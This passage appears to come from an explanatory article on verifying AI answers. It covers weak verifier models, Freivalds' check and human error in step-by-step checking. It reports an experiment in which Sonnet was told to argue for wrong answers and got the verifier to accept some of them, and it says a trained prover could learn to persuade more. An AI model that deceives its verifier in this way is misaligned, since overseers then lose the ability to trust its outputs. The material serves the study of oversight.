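| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last Exam | 73.5% | 36.9% | 0.37 |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. The difference may be due to chance, but a verifier with a *J* near zero would give a policy no useful training signal. The dialogue did not make up for the verifier's lack of knowledge. A stronger pair did better on the same questions, but still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

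The researchers also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, and 9.1% when Sonnet was told that the verifier was a smaller model. These rates are fairly low, but Sonnet was only instructed to do this, not trained to. A policy rewarded each time a wrong answer was accepted could learn more convincing arguments, as the sneaky provers did. More rounds or more judges would help less than the formula suggests, because models tend to miss the same errors.

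One remedy is to combine free questioning with a check that has a proven error bound, so that the verifier can choose some of its own questions and still have a guarantee. For example, in each round the verifier could run Freivalds' check with a probability of one half and otherwise ask any question it chooses. Even if its own questions catch nothing, a false claim passes each round with a probability of at most 75%. Bringing the error below 5% then takes eleven rounds, compared with five rounds of Freivalds' check alone.

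People who carry out the checks make mistakes too, and splitting the work into small steps can reduce those mistakes. In an example with assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five Freivalds checks in the same total time. The Freivalds checks lower the chance of accepting a wrong product from 6.2% to 3.3%, but they also lower the chance of accepting a correct one from 93.8% to 91.1%, because each extra step is another opportunity for error. Zhang and colleagues have not tested this on people, and they cite an earlier experiment in which people who each judged one step of an argument disagreed widely and reached unreliable verdicts.

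Small checks also help little if each covers only a tiny part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If one requirement fails, a random check finds it only 1% of the time. A person who performs each check correctly 90% of the time would need more than 300 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%, so checking all 100 requirements directly would be quicker.
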